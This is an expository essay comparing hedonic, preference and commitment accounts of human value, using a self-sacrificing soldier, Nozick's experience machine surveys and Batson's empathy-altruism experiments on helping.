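# Preferences, pleasure or commitment: how best to model what humans value

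## Three accounts of what people value, and what self-sacrifice can test

Human values are the things people care about that guide their choices and how they live. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have modelled them in three main ways: as states that feel good, as preferences over outcomes, and as commitments that govern a person's other goals. All three models fit most everyday choices. Someone who orders coffee rather than tea likes the taste, ranks coffee above tea, and breaks no commitment by drinking it. The models diverge when a person makes a large sacrifice, especially when that person chooses to die.

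The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* entry lists several standard counterexamples to the claim that only pleasure and pain motivate people, including a soldier who accepts a painful death to save her comrades. Suppose she knew that if she retreated alone, she would have a long and mostly happy life but her comrades would die. An invented case isn't evidence about real soldiers, but it lets us specify facts that are usually uncertain in real cases.

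The hedonic account is the view that people ultimately value how their experience feels, pleasant or unpleasant. A hedonist therefore has to explain the soldier's sacrifice by a feeling she wanted to have or avoid. Perhaps she believed that her death would bring her a joyful afterlife, or perhaps she wanted the half-second of sweetness that comes with being a hero (the encyclopedia entry gives both as possible hedonist explanations). Or perhaps she could not face the guilt of leaving. Philosophers disagree about what pleasure is, and some treat it as an attitude of being pleased about something, which need not feel like anything. In the simplest hedonic account, pleasure is a feeling. This version is also easier to test, since a pleasure with no feel to it is hard to tell apart from a satisfied preference.

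On the preference account, to value anything is to rank it above the alternatives. The soldier ranked "I die and they live" above "I live and they die" and acted on that ranking, but we can't infer from this how she felt.

According to the commitment account, some values are lasting commitments that govern a person's other goals and can bind her even against her own welfare or inclination. On this account, the soldier had committed herself to her unit long before that day, and she did not treat her wish to live as a reason to reconsider. The idea owes much to the economist Amartya Sen. As Peter and Schmid (2005) recount in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, his 1977 essay *Rational Fools* distinguished commitment from both narrow self-interest and sympathy.

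### Rankings and utility numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". "She values her comrades" does not state a preference in this sense, because it doesn't compare them with anything.

Economists often use a function u to assign numbers, called utilities, to the items in a ranking, so that a person prefers X to Y if and only if u(X) > u(Y). Only the order of the numbers matters. If the soldier prefers her comrades' survival to her own, 2 and 1 represent that preference, and so do 900 and 3. Saying that the outcome she chose had "more utility" for her only repeats that she preferred it.

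The word "utility" is misleading because it used to mean the amount of pleasure an option would yield. Economists assumed that people chose in pursuit of pleasure, and they derived preferences from those amounts. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure the amounts, and that social scientists should confine themselves to comparisons of better and worse. After that, economists started with how people ranked their options and derived the utility numbers from the ranking.

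Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how gambles can make the numbers more informative. Suppose the soldier's best outcome, that everyone lives, has a value of 1, and her worst, that only she lives, has a value of 0. She can choose between the certainty that she dies and the others live, and a gamble with probability p that everyone lives and probability 1 − p that only she does. If she is indifferent when p is 0.8, the certain outcome has a value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. This value reflects one aspect of the strength of her preference, which is how much risk to her comrades she would accept for a chance to survive with them. It still does not measure feeling, and the end points 0 and 1 are arbitrary.

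All of this assumes that a person's ranking is complete (she can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (if she ranks X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, she ranks X at least as high as Z). People do not always have such a ranking. For example, a soldier deciding whom to save may be unable to say whether the death of two acquaintances would be worse than the death of one friend. She then has no complete ranking for the numbers to represent.

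Other people can infer a person's ranking from what she chooses, and a preference inferred this way is called a revealed preference. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choice, with no reference to mental states, but most economists have not gone that far. Under that definition, "she preferred it" would just mean that she chose it, so the preference could no longer explain the choice.

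### Cause, value and welfare

Discussions of the soldier tend to run three questions together:

- What caused the act?
- What did the agent value?
- What was good for the agent?

Jeremy Bentham made a related claim in the opening lines of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, that pleasure and pain determine both what people will do and what they ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on hedonism separates the two ideas. Psychological hedonism, in its usual form, is the claim that every human action ultimately aims at the agent's own pleasure or relief from pain. This is an empirical claim that evidence about motives could refute. Ethical hedonism is the claim that only pleasure has value and only pain has disvalue. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other.

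In ordinary life, too, something other than a person's values can cause her behavior. A soldier who panicked and ran might still have valued her comrades' lives above her own, because it was fear that made her run. If another soldier stayed only because she was frozen with terror, her staying didn't express a value, even if it saved everyone.

The question of what was good for the agent is about welfare, which is how well a life goes for the person living it. People value many things that do little or nothing for their welfare. The soldier may care a great deal that her comrades grow old, even though she will not be alive to enjoy it.

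An account can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. On welfare, the hedonist can give the clear and believable answer that the soldier lost decades of mostly pleasant life and died painfully. In a note to *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice* (1980), the philosopher Mark Overvold pointed out that if self-interest consists wholly in pleasure and the avoidance of pain, self-sacrifice is easy to define as a voluntary act that the agent correctly believes will bring her less pleasure than she could have had. He did not adopt this definition, because he thought that knowledge and achievement also make a life go better.

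The hedonist is in a weaker position when explaining why the soldier acted. The half-second of heroic pleasure is little compared with the forty years of life he gave up, and nobody has any evidence that he was seeking it. Joseph Butler observed in 1729 that people want esteem, love and knowledge, and David Hume added vengeance and the happiness of others. In these cases people want something other than their own pleasure, even if getting it pleases them.

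The preference account has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It describes what the soldier valued without inventing a hidden motive. But the crudest theory of welfare based on it holds that whatever a person most wants is best for her, which oddly implies that dying was the best thing for the soldier. Overvold argued on such grounds that theories of this kind make self-sacrifice impossible. The commitment account fits what a soldier in her place might say, for instance that leaving was out of the question. By itself it doesn't cover welfare, so anyone who holds it needs a separate theory of what makes a life go well before they can say how much she lost.

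### What counts as self-sacrifice

Self-sacrifice is a voluntary, informed act that leaves the agent worse off overall than an available alternative would have. *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood 2011) uses the same three conditions. Most of the difficulty lies in the last, which requires comparing the whole life the agent leads if she performs the act with the lives she would have led otherwise. Whether an act meets this condition therefore depends a good deal on what the alternatives were. If the soldier had been about to die whatever she did, staying would have shortened her life by a few minutes at most.

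The comparison explains why delayed gratification does not count as self-sacrifice. A student who gives up her evenings for a degree that benefits her far more may feel that she is making a sacrifice, but she is trading a smaller good for a larger one. Heathwood applies the same reasoning to a harder case, a donor who would feel so guilty keeping his money that he is better off giving it away. Heathwood would not call the gift a literal sacrifice, though the donor may still deserve praise for it. Similarly, if survival would have left the soldier in a misery worse than death, she sacrificed nothing on balance, however brave she was. This is why the example stipulates a mostly happy life.

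Self-sacrifice also requires the agent to know that her act will leave her worse off. Suppose a soldier dies when she steps on a hidden mine, and the explosion saves her friends by alerting them. She did not sacrifice herself, because she chose neither to die nor to save them.

Overvold called an act voluntary if it was the one the agent most wanted to perform, and he used "want" to cover any motive, including a sense of duty. In that sense it is trivially true that the soldier did what she wanted, so this doesn't show whether she was selfish.

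Overvold's definition is broader than ordinary usage in some ways. He conceded that his conditions include trivial losses, whereas most people would reserve the term for very great ones. Other philosophers require that the act aim to benefit someone else. Carbonell distinguishes "sacrifices of self", in which the loss changes the self significantly or damages it. The soldier's death qualifies on any of these readings.

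Martyrdom is accepting death rather than abandoning a belief, cause or community. It overlaps with self-sacrifice but is not the same. The soldier dies to save people, whereas a martyr may save nobody. A martyr who is certain of paradise also expects to gain more than she loses, so in her own view she is making no net sacrifice. If she is mistaken, her loss is real, but she does not know about it.

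### Goals about goals

The commitment account depends on some goals having authority over others. A meta-goal is a goal about which other goals to hold or pursue, such as keeping a community's cooperation going. For example, a farmer whose village shares a single irrigation channel wants the sharing to last, so she takes water only on her turn, reports her own cousin for taking extra, and drops a plan to grow a thirstier crop. Her goal of lasting cooperation determines which other goals she may pursue, rather than being one more goal alongside the crop and her cousin's goodwill.

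The other example comes from Rigoli (2021), *The psychology of ultimate values*, in which Alexander the Great eats to be fit for battle and prays to win the gods' favour for his campaigns. Both activities serve his goal of conquest. Rigoli calls such a goal an ultimate value and offers a mathematical model of how a person might come to have one. The model starts from experiences that are good or bad by nature, such as food, pain and admiration. The person then asks which general aim would bring the most reward across all the situations he expects to face.

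In Rigoli's illustration, Alexander chooses between conquest, philosophy and luxury. Pursuing conquest gives him a 0.9 chance of reward on the battlefield, 0.4 in the palace and 0.9 in the public square, an average of about 0.73 if he spends equal time in each. Philosophy and luxury both average about 0.37. So he settles on conquest and pursues it everywhere, even in the palace, where drinking would have given him a 0.6 chance of reward. The probabilities are invented, and the model is only a proposal about how the brain works. But it shows how a goal adopted because it brings good feelings could later guide someone's actions even at the expense of those feelings. So even if the soldier's loyalty began as a source of pleasure, as a hedonist might claim, pleasure may not be what she valued on the day she died.

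A defender of the preference account can accept all of this, since a preference ranking can have a meta-goal at the top. The preference and commitment accounts disagree mainly about whether a commitment is more than a very strong preference.

### Three tests

One test of each account is whether it predicts the choice in each case, since all three can easily explain a choice once it is known. A hedonist can suppose that the person felt a moment of pleasure, an economist can infer the person's ranking of the options from the act, and a believer in commitments can infer that the person was keeping a vow. Hedonists sometimes argue that theirs is the simplest theory because pleasure can account for every motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on hedonism gives the good reply that the same argument could be made for survival or integrity. Prediction requires evidence from before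 the act, such as what the soldier believed about an afterlife, how she had ranked smaller risks, or what she had promised and to whom.

Another test is whether the account fits the reasons the agent acted on, so far as anyone can discover them. Her own statement is evidence but not proof, because people misread their motives. Still, if she says she acted for her friends, a theorist who claims she did it for the good feeling it gave her needs evidence beyond the theory.

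The remaining test is whether the account can allow that the agent lost something. This test can conflict with the test of prediction, because an easy way to predict that a person will die for others is to find some benefit in it for her, and the larger the benefit, the smaller her loss. If the soldier was certain of paradise, a hedonist can easily predict her choice, but must then say that, as she saw it, she was giving up nothing on balance.

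## The experience machine: whether people value only how life feels

A hedonist who wants to predict choices, and not just explain them afterwards, needs some way to add up feelings. Bentham's method was to judge a pleasure by how intense it is, how long it will last, how likely it is, how soon it will come, whether it will lead to more pleasure or to pain, and how many people it will reach. Someone who cares only about her own pleasure can ignore the number of people. If the pleasure is also certain, immediate and free of after-effects, only intensity and duration matter.

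In the 1990s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman revived Bentham's idea as "experienced utility", which is how good or bad a person feels from moment to moment, summed over time. Suppose someone rates each hour of an evening from −10 to 10. Dinner with friends gives her three hours at 4 and an hour of washing-up at −2, so it scores 3 × 4 − 2 = 10. A concert gives her two hours at 7 and two hours in traffic at −1, so it scores 2 × 7 − 2 × 1 = 12. The concert has more experienced utility even if she would choose the dinner. Kahneman and his co-authors called what people choose "decision utility".

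These numbers must contain more information than the utilities that economists derive from a ranking. An hour at 6 must be worth two hours at 3, and 0 must stand for a feeling that is neither good nor bad. The sum also doesn't depend on the order in which feelings come. In *The Experience Machine* (1974, with a second part from 1989), the philosopher Robert Nozick compared a life that gets steadily happier with one that gets steadily less happy. If five successive decades score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in one life and 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the other, both lives total 15. Nozick thought most people would prefer the rising life and would give up a little total happiness to have it.

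### Sensation or attitude

Pleasures are easiest to add up if pleasure is a single sensation, like warmth, that varies in strength. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, gives two reasons to reject this view. First, no single sensation runs through everything people enjoy. Second, a person who wants peace and quiet rather than pleasant sensations, and gets it, would count as badly off on this view even though she is perfectly content.

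He prefers to treat pleasure as an attitude. On this view the lover of quiet has plenty of pleasure, because she is pleased that it is quiet. A sensation is pleasant if the person feeling it is pleased to be feeling it. The view also accounts for a masochist, who is pleased to feel something that would hurt most people.

Heathwood uses this view of pleasure to argue that the best hedonist theory of welfare and the best desire theory are the same theory. A desire theory holds that a life goes better when the person gets what she wants. He narrows it to things she wants for their own sake, at the time she wants them, and only if she believes she has them. The requirement of belief deals with an example of Derek Parfit's, in which someone hopes that a sick stranger will recover and never learns that he did. It would be odd to say that the recovery made the well-wisher's own life better. The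 best hedonism, for its part, counts how strongly a person is pleased by things for their own sake. Heathwood then asks what being pleased consists in:

- A person is pleased that p, for its own sake, if and only if she wants p for its own sake and believes that p is true.

If he is right, the two theories count the same states and give every life the same score.

Two of Heathwood's own experiences seem to be counterexamples to the theory. He wanted a bowl of Froot Loops, a sugary cereal from his childhood, and hated it when he got it. He also enjoyed an unexpected shoulder massage that he hadn't wanted beforehand. He replies that he lost the desire for the cereal at the first bite and began to want the massage as soon as he felt it. Such quick changes in desire look convenient for the theory, but there is some evidence for them: he wanted to spit the cereal out, and he would have asked for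 the massage to go on.

This is a claim about welfare and doesn't imply that people want only pleasure. It also leaves open whether the things that please a person have to be real. Heathwood thinks they don't, but he notes that hedonists and desire theorists could both add a requirement that the person's beliefs be true. The experience machine tests whether this requirement is needed.

### Nozick's machine

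The machine stimulates the brain of a person floating in a tank and gives her any experience she likes, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. In the 1974 version she comes out briefly every two years to pick the next two years of experiences, while in the 1989 version she enters for life. Inside, she doesn't know she is in a machine. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside.

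Nozick expected most readers to refuse, and he suggested three reasons. People want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought someone who had spent years in a tank would not be brave, kind or any other sort. They also want contact with a reality that humans did not make. He then imagined further machines to meet these wants one at a time, including one that, before you plugged in, would turn you into the person you wanted to be. He thought people would still refuse, because they want to live their lives themselves.

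His argument about what people value has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a person values only how her experience feels, she will accept a machine that makes it feel better than real life would.
2. Most people would refuse the machine.
3. They would not be refusing because of duties to others, distrust of the machine, or anything else that the scenario tells them to ignore.
4. So most people value something besides how their experience feels.

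An argument about welfare needs a further step, from what people value to what is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* entry points out that this step is not deductively valid. Most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that anyone who doesn't is making a mistake. The entry instead recommends an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people care about living in reality because it makes a life go better.

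Nozick held that contact with reality is important whether or not anyone desires it, so he did not mean to defend the preference account. Some people would gladly plug in, and a standard desire theory implies that the machine would be good for them. In another paper called *The Experience Machine*, Bramble (2016) also questions the common view that only hedonists need to worry about the example.

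### Testing the refusals

In a survey by Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 66 of 79 students (84%) preferred reality to the machine in Nozick's 1974 version. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused the machine did so for reasons the scenario was meant to exclude, such as the risk that it might break down. Even without these students, about 44 refused and 13 accepted. Philosophers were no better at keeping to the scenario in a study by Löhr (2018), *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, where 46% of those who chose reality misimagined the case in some way, compared with 39% of the laypeople.

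A more serious objection is that people may refuse because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed checking this by asking people to imagine that they are already in a machine and can leave. Felipe De Brigard tried this on 72 American undergraduates and published the results in 2010. Of those told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine, compared with 50% of those told that they were really millionaires in Monaco.

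The encyclopedia entry contrasts the 84% who chose reality in Weijers's survey with 13% in De Brigard's, and attributes the difference to status quo bias. But Weijers's notes show that the 13% (3 of 24 students) comes from the prison version, where staying in the machine also avoids a miserable life. The Monaco version is better evidence of a bias, because half the students stayed in the machine even though their real life was attractive. When De Brigard stressed that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, without giving other details, 59% stayed. The philosopher Basil Smith asked a similar question of a more varied sample from two countries, and 71% stayed.

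Smith also objected that leaving De Brigard's machine means losing one's relationships, which is not clearly true of entering Nozick's. Someone who stays to keep her friends is not being irrational, and she may not be seeking pleasure either.

Even if people refuse the machine because they are biased toward the life they have, their refusal counts against the hedonic account of what people value, since they are turning down extra pleasure to keep that life. A hedonist could reply that they are avoiding the distress of plugging in. That may be true of some refusals, but nobody has shown that it explains most of them. The bias is a bigger problem for the argument about welfare. If people choose reality only because they are used to it, their choices are poor evidence that reality is good for them. De Brigard still makes this objection. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds risk aversion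 as another possible cause and points to users of virtual worlds such as Second Life who find them meaningful.

Weijers tried to remove the bias with a story about a stranger named Boris. Without knowing it, Boris has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, and nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one of the two for good. About 80 students were asked which was best for Boris himself, and 55% chose the machine. In an earlier round, 60% (75 of 124) chose the machine, compared with 48% (45 of 93) when the story left out the half-and-half history. So the history probably increased the share choosing the machine, but only by about 12 percentage points.

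Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, replied that Boris would be far happier in the machine. Someone could value reality and still think that so much extra happiness outweighs it. De Brigard's results fit this reading. Far more of his students chose to stay in the machine when their real life was in prison than when they were rich in Monaco. Even in a scenario that favoured the machine, 45% of Weijers's students thought the less enjoyable real life was better for Boris.

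Cosker-Rowland then gave 81 people recruited online a revised story in which Boris would be equally happy either way and his past pleasures were evenly split between the machine and reality. This time 73 (90%) chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The encyclopedia entry calls the study badly flawed because nobody could answer that the two lives were equally good. This criticism seems too strong, because participants had to explain their choice and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A better objection is that Boris gives up no happiness for reality in this version, so anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should choose it. We can therefore infer from the 90% result that few people are sure reality is worthless, but not how much happiness they would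 give up for it.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. Only 29% of their participants accepted the machine, but 53% accepted the pill. A pill is also more familiar than the machine, so the comparison doesn't show whether people dislike strange technology or care about contact with the world. Nearly half refused the pill even though it would have left them in the real world. Perhaps they wanted their feelings to fit what was happening to them.

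### What people choose and what they think would make them happier

*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) used 13 choices more familiar than whether to live in a tank, such as one between a job paying $80,000 that allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 that allows six. The researchers surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a Denver waiting room, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative phone survey, and 633 Cornell students. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied.

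The two answers matched 83% of the time. The rate depended heavily on the choice, as these results for the students show. The results exclude students who expected to be equally happy either way.

| Choice | Chose the option they expected to be happier with | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 95% | None: 2% one way, 3% the other |
| Family visit or money | 83% | 12% expected to be happier with the visit but chose the money |
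| Time or money | 81% | 14% expected to be happier with the time but chose the money |
| Sleep or income | 75% | 23% expected to be happier with the sleep but chose the income |
| Sociable or selective college | 75% | 22% expected to be happier at the sociable college but chose the selective one |
| Interest or practical career | 62% | 35% expected to be happier following their interest but chose the career |

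For the bigger decisions, the mismatches go mostly in one direction, whereas random slips should go about equally in both, as the mismatches for the fruit do. In every scenario that offered more money, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

To find out what else mattered, Benjamin and colleagues had the students rate each option on eleven other aspects of life, such as health, romance and social status. Expected happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in choices, the other eleven aspects together for 21%, and all twelve for 41%. Once expected happiness was in the model, sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status added the most. But a one-point rise in expected happiness went with a 0.46-point rise on the six-point choice scale, while a one-point rise in purpose went with a rise of only 0.12 points.

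This seems to support the hedonic account as a rough guide to choice, but people who say that an option would make them "happier" may not be talking only about feelings. In the Denver sample, answers about happiness differed from choices 17% of the time, while answers about satisfaction with life differed only 11% of the time. So the question furthest from momentary feeling predicted choice best. Some members of the same team later asked people what they had in mind when they answered such questions. *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, in UCLA Anderson Review, reports that many had been thinking of family and friends as well as themselves. Kahneman came to doubt that people maximise happiness. In a 2018 interview he said that they want to be satisfied with themselves and their lives, and that this leads to quite different choices.

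The choices in the 2012 surveys were hypothetical, and asking the same people both questions may have exaggerated the gap. The average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and 7.4 when different people did. Some of the mismatches may also be mistakes. The psychologist Christopher Hsee has argued that, when choosing, people give too much weight to things they can count, such as pay, and too little to how they will feel. On that explanation, a student who takes the higher salary wants to be happy but gives pay too much weight.

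This is less convincing when people have spent years preparing for a decision. For a paper published in 2014, researchers surveyed students from 23 American medical schools who had just ranked the hospitals where they hoped to train. According to UCLA Anderson Review, their rankings matched their predictions of happiness and life satisfaction about 70% to 80% of the time. Some instead preferred a more prestigious programme, or one in a place that suited their spouse. It's unlikely that so many of them misjudged one of the biggest decisions of their lives.

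In other studies, the team listed 136 aspects of life and asked people to choose between small improvements in two at a time, such as a little more love or a little more control over their lives. Health ranked near the top, but long life did not. People cared a good deal about living morally and about taking part in politics and their community. Feeling happy ranked only moderately high, and anxiety hardly mattered. Happiness may have done better in the 2012 surveys because people took "happier" partly as a summary of everything good about an option, whereas in the later studies they compared feeling happy with other good things separately.

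### Whether reality is good for the person

A medical student who takes a less enjoyable post so that her husband can live where he wants evidently values something besides her own happiness. A hedonist about welfare can agree, and can say that she, like the soldier, has given up some of her own welfare.

Cases of deception are harder for hedonists to explain. Nozick described a man who is proud of his art and happy with his family, and who never finds out that his critics laugh at him, his wife is unfaithful and his children detest him. Few parents would want this life for a child, however pleasant it felt. Heathwood replies that such a life can be high in welfare but low in dignity or achievement, and that people rate it lower for that reason. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer similarly argue that people may judge a life in reality morally better than one in the machine, because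 it does some good in the world, without judging it better for the person who lives it.

Cosker-Rowland told participants to consider only what was best for Boris and to ignore the effects on everyone else. They may not have managed this, but 90% chose reality, and most of them said that reality matters in itself. A hedonist about welfare has to say that they were mistaken or were answering a different question, and a survey can't rule that out. Anyone who thinks they were right still has to say how much happiness Boris should give up for a real life. When the real life was much less enjoyable, Weijers's students favoured the machine by 55 to 45.

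## Helping a stranger when leaving is easy: whether altruism is a search for relief

If people refuse the experience machine only to avoid the distress of plugging in, perhaps they also help others only to relieve their own distress. According to an old newspaper story, Abraham Lincoln got out of a coach to pull some piglets from the mud. He told his companion that this was pure selfishness, because he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had driven on.

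A psychological hedonist can appeal to motives other than relief from distress. For example, a soldier who dies for her comrades might do so to avoid guilt, to feel pride or in the hope of an afterlife. *Altruism*, an article in the online magazine In-Mind, adds that soldiers who dive on a grenade may want admiration or may not realise that they will be killed.

A last moment of pride is unlikely to explain why a soldier would die for her comrades. Suppose again that people rate each hour from −10 to 10. Forty years contain about 233,600 waking hours, so if those hours would average 1, she gives up 233,600 points by dying. Half a second of pride would have to score about 1.7 billion to make up for this, but the scale stops at 10. Shame is a more promising explanation. If she expects to be so ashamed of running away that her remaining hours will average −1, then she expects a higher total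 from dying now, even without a last moment of satisfaction. The hedonist can explain her act by assuming only that she believed this, but if she was right, her death was not a self-sacrifice.

A hedonist can also stop adding up pleasures and pains and say that the soldier chose whichever option was less painful to think about at that moment. This may be true, but it makes the painful thought a cause of her act, not its goal. If her goal had been relief, a drug that stopped her caring about her comrades would have served her as well as saving them did.

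### Butler's reply

Psychological hedonism is one form of psychological egoism, the view that people ultimately aim only at their own benefit. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, gives the example of Pam, who rescues Jim from a burning office building. An egoist can agree that Pam wants Jim to be safe, but denies that this is an ultimate desire, one she holds for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* illustrates the distinction with someone who wants to go to Main Street only because the best espresso is there. According to the hedonist, Pam likewise wants Jim to be safe only as a means to feeling good herself.

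Butler, an English bishop, argued that this has the order backwards, because the pleasure of helping presupposes a desire for something other than pleasure. Pam is pleased that Jim is safe because she wanted him to be safe. If she had not cared about him, his rescue would have given her no pleasure.

Butler's argument shows that Pam's pleasure is no evidence that she was selfish, but not that her desire for Jim's safety was an ultimate one. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson point out that the desire could come before the pleasure, as Butler says, and still be a means to it. Pam might have wanted Jim to be safe because she expected to feel good about it.

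The argument also has little force against explanations based on relief. A scream can upset someone who has no prior wish for anybody's good, and she may help just to make it stop.

### Elaine and the electric shocks

Someone who only wants relief should take the easiest way of getting it, and walking away is often easier than helping. The psychologist Daniel Batson used this reasoning to test whether people help in order to get relief. He distinguished personal distress, which is feeling upset, alarmed or anxious oneself at another person's suffering, from empathy, which is feeling sympathetic, compassionate or tender towards the sufferer. According to his empathy-altruism hypothesis, empathy makes people want the other person's good for its own sake. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), he contrasts this with La Rochefoucauld's remark that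 even the most disinterested love is "a kind of bargain".

In the first experiment in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation* (1981), Batson and his colleagues had 44 female students watch another student, "Elaine", do a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. The students thought they were seeing her live on closed-circuit television, but Elaine was an actor on a video. After two trials she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to mild shocks. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

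The researchers varied two things:

- **Empathy.** Each student read a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. For half of them, her answers closely matched their own, which earlier work suggested would make them feel more empathy. For the others, her answers were very different.
- **Ease of escape.** Half the students could leave at once if they refused. The others would have to watch Elaine go through eight more trials.

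Both hypotheses imply that students with little empathy will help less when they can easily leave, since they mostly feel personal distress and leaving ends it. The predictions differ for students with a lot of empathy. If these students want relief, an easy exit should reduce their helping too. If they want Elaine to stop suffering, they should help about as often with or without an easy exit, because leaving wouldn't end her suffering.

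The share of students who agreed to take the shocks was as follows.

| | Leaving is easy | Leaving means watching more |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

Each group had 11 students, so 91% is ten people and 82% is nine. The easy exit made almost no difference to how many high-empathy students helped, but it cut the number of low-empathy helpers from seven to two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Batson's team later found the same pattern when they varied empathy and ease of escape by other methods and used another kind of need.

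An egoist can reply that leaving the room doesn't always end the distress. Someone who abandoned her mother in serious trouble wouldn't expect to forget about it on the way home. Perhaps the high-empathy students expected Elaine to stay on their minds, and so helped because it was the only way to get relief. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by leading some participants to think they could easily put the victim out of mind. Among these participants, those who felt more empathy still helped more.

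The altruism that Batson found had limits. In a later experiment, his team told participants that the shocks would be at the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even people who felt a good deal of empathy then tended to leave if they could. This result is compatible with the empathy-altruism hypothesis, because a real desire to help can be weaker than the desire to avoid pain. But it means the Elaine experiments provide little evidence about whether anyone would die for another person's sake.

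### Sadness, disapproval and oneness

In 1987 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues proposed that empathy makes people sad, and that they help because doing good cheers them up. This would explain why the high-empathy students helped even when they could easily leave, because leaving would have spared them the sight of Elaine but would not have lifted their mood. Cialdini's team gave participants a placebo and told some of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while, so they would not expect helping to improve it. These participants helped less, even when they felt empathy for the victim.

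Batson's team replied in 1989 with the opposite manipulation, leading some participants to expect that a cheerful film would soon improve their mood whether or not they helped. Someone who helps only to feel better then has less reason to help, but the high-empathy participants helped just as readily. David Schroeder and colleagues had also used the mood-fixing placebo in 1988, and their results fit Batson's hypothesis better than Cialdini's. On balance, relief from sadness probably explains some helping but not the effect of empathy.

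People may also help because they fear what others will think of them if they refuse. In a 1986 experiment by Jim Fultz, Batson and others, students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student who hoped to find a friend. The researchers told some students to imagine how Janet felt and others to stay objective, then invited everyone to spend time with her. For half the students, the choice was completely private. They answered in a sealed envelope, and Janet would never learn that anyone had asked them. Even in this group, students who had imagined her feelings offered more time than those who had stayed objective.

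Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) acknowledged that Batson's hypothesis had survived a series of such challenges, including tests of guilt and shame. But they argued that empathy goes along with a sense of oneness with the victim, and that people help because of the oneness. To measure it, they asked participants which of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles best described the relationship, and how far they would use the word "we". In three studies, oneness seemed to account for helping and empathy seemed to add nothing. If helpers see the victim as part of themselves, a hedonist can say they help for the sake of their own feelings.

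This reply relies on an ambiguity between being someone and feeling close to them. A 30-year-old who saves for her old age is being prudent, not altruistic, because she is the person who will benefit. Choosing two overlapping circles doesn't show that a student thinks she is Elaine. If she did, she would be mistaken about which of them was getting the shocks. More likely she feels close or similar to Elaine, and people can feel close to someone and still want that person's good for its own sake. Batson's team also responded to the 1997 paper with two experiments that corrected what they saw as flaws in its methods, and in these experiments empathy clearly contributed to helping.

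### Larger samples

Each group had 11 students, so chance could have produced or exaggerated some of these results. In 2018 William McAuliffe and colleagues tested 680 people online after publishing their hypotheses and methods. According to the Stanford entry, they found clear support for the link between empathy and helping.

The evidence that empathy causes the helping is weaker. In *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024) repeated the Janet experiment with 280 students. Those who reported more empathy volunteered more time, but telling people to imagine the other student's feelings had no significant effect on how much time they gave. The instruction raised reported empathy by only about a third of a standard deviation, which may have been too little to change what people did. *Empathy and Prosocial Learning* reports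 three experiments in which 1,188 people had to learn by trial and error which choices would benefit someone in real need. Attempts to increase their empathy did not help them learn.

So empathic people help more, but this may be partly because the same people are inclined both to feel empathy and to help. This is a problem for Batson's account of where the desire to help comes from. But it gives hedonism little support, because the test for a selfish motive, which compared public and private choices, also found no significant difference in how much time people offered.

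McCauley and colleagues found hints of more than one motive. Students who agreed more strongly that people should care for those in need volunteered more, particularly in private. Students who cared more about being seen as moral also volunteered more, but mainly in public. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, had already argued that people help for several reasons.

### Why evolution might favour several motives

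Sober and Wilson defend this kind of pluralism with an argument about parents. Natural selection favours parents who look after their children, and it could produce such parents in different ways. A purely hedonistic parent notices that her child is in trouble, feels bad, believes that helping will end the bad feeling, and therefore helps. If any of these steps fails, she doesn't help. A parent who wants her child's welfare for its own sake doesn't need the bad feeling or the belief about how to end it.

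A parent with both motives has a backup if one fails. Suppose each motive works 90% of the time and the two fail independently. The chance that at least one works is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%. Sober and Wilson also see no reason why altruistic desires would have been less available to natural selection or would use more energy. They conclude that people probably evolved to have both kinds of ultimate desire.

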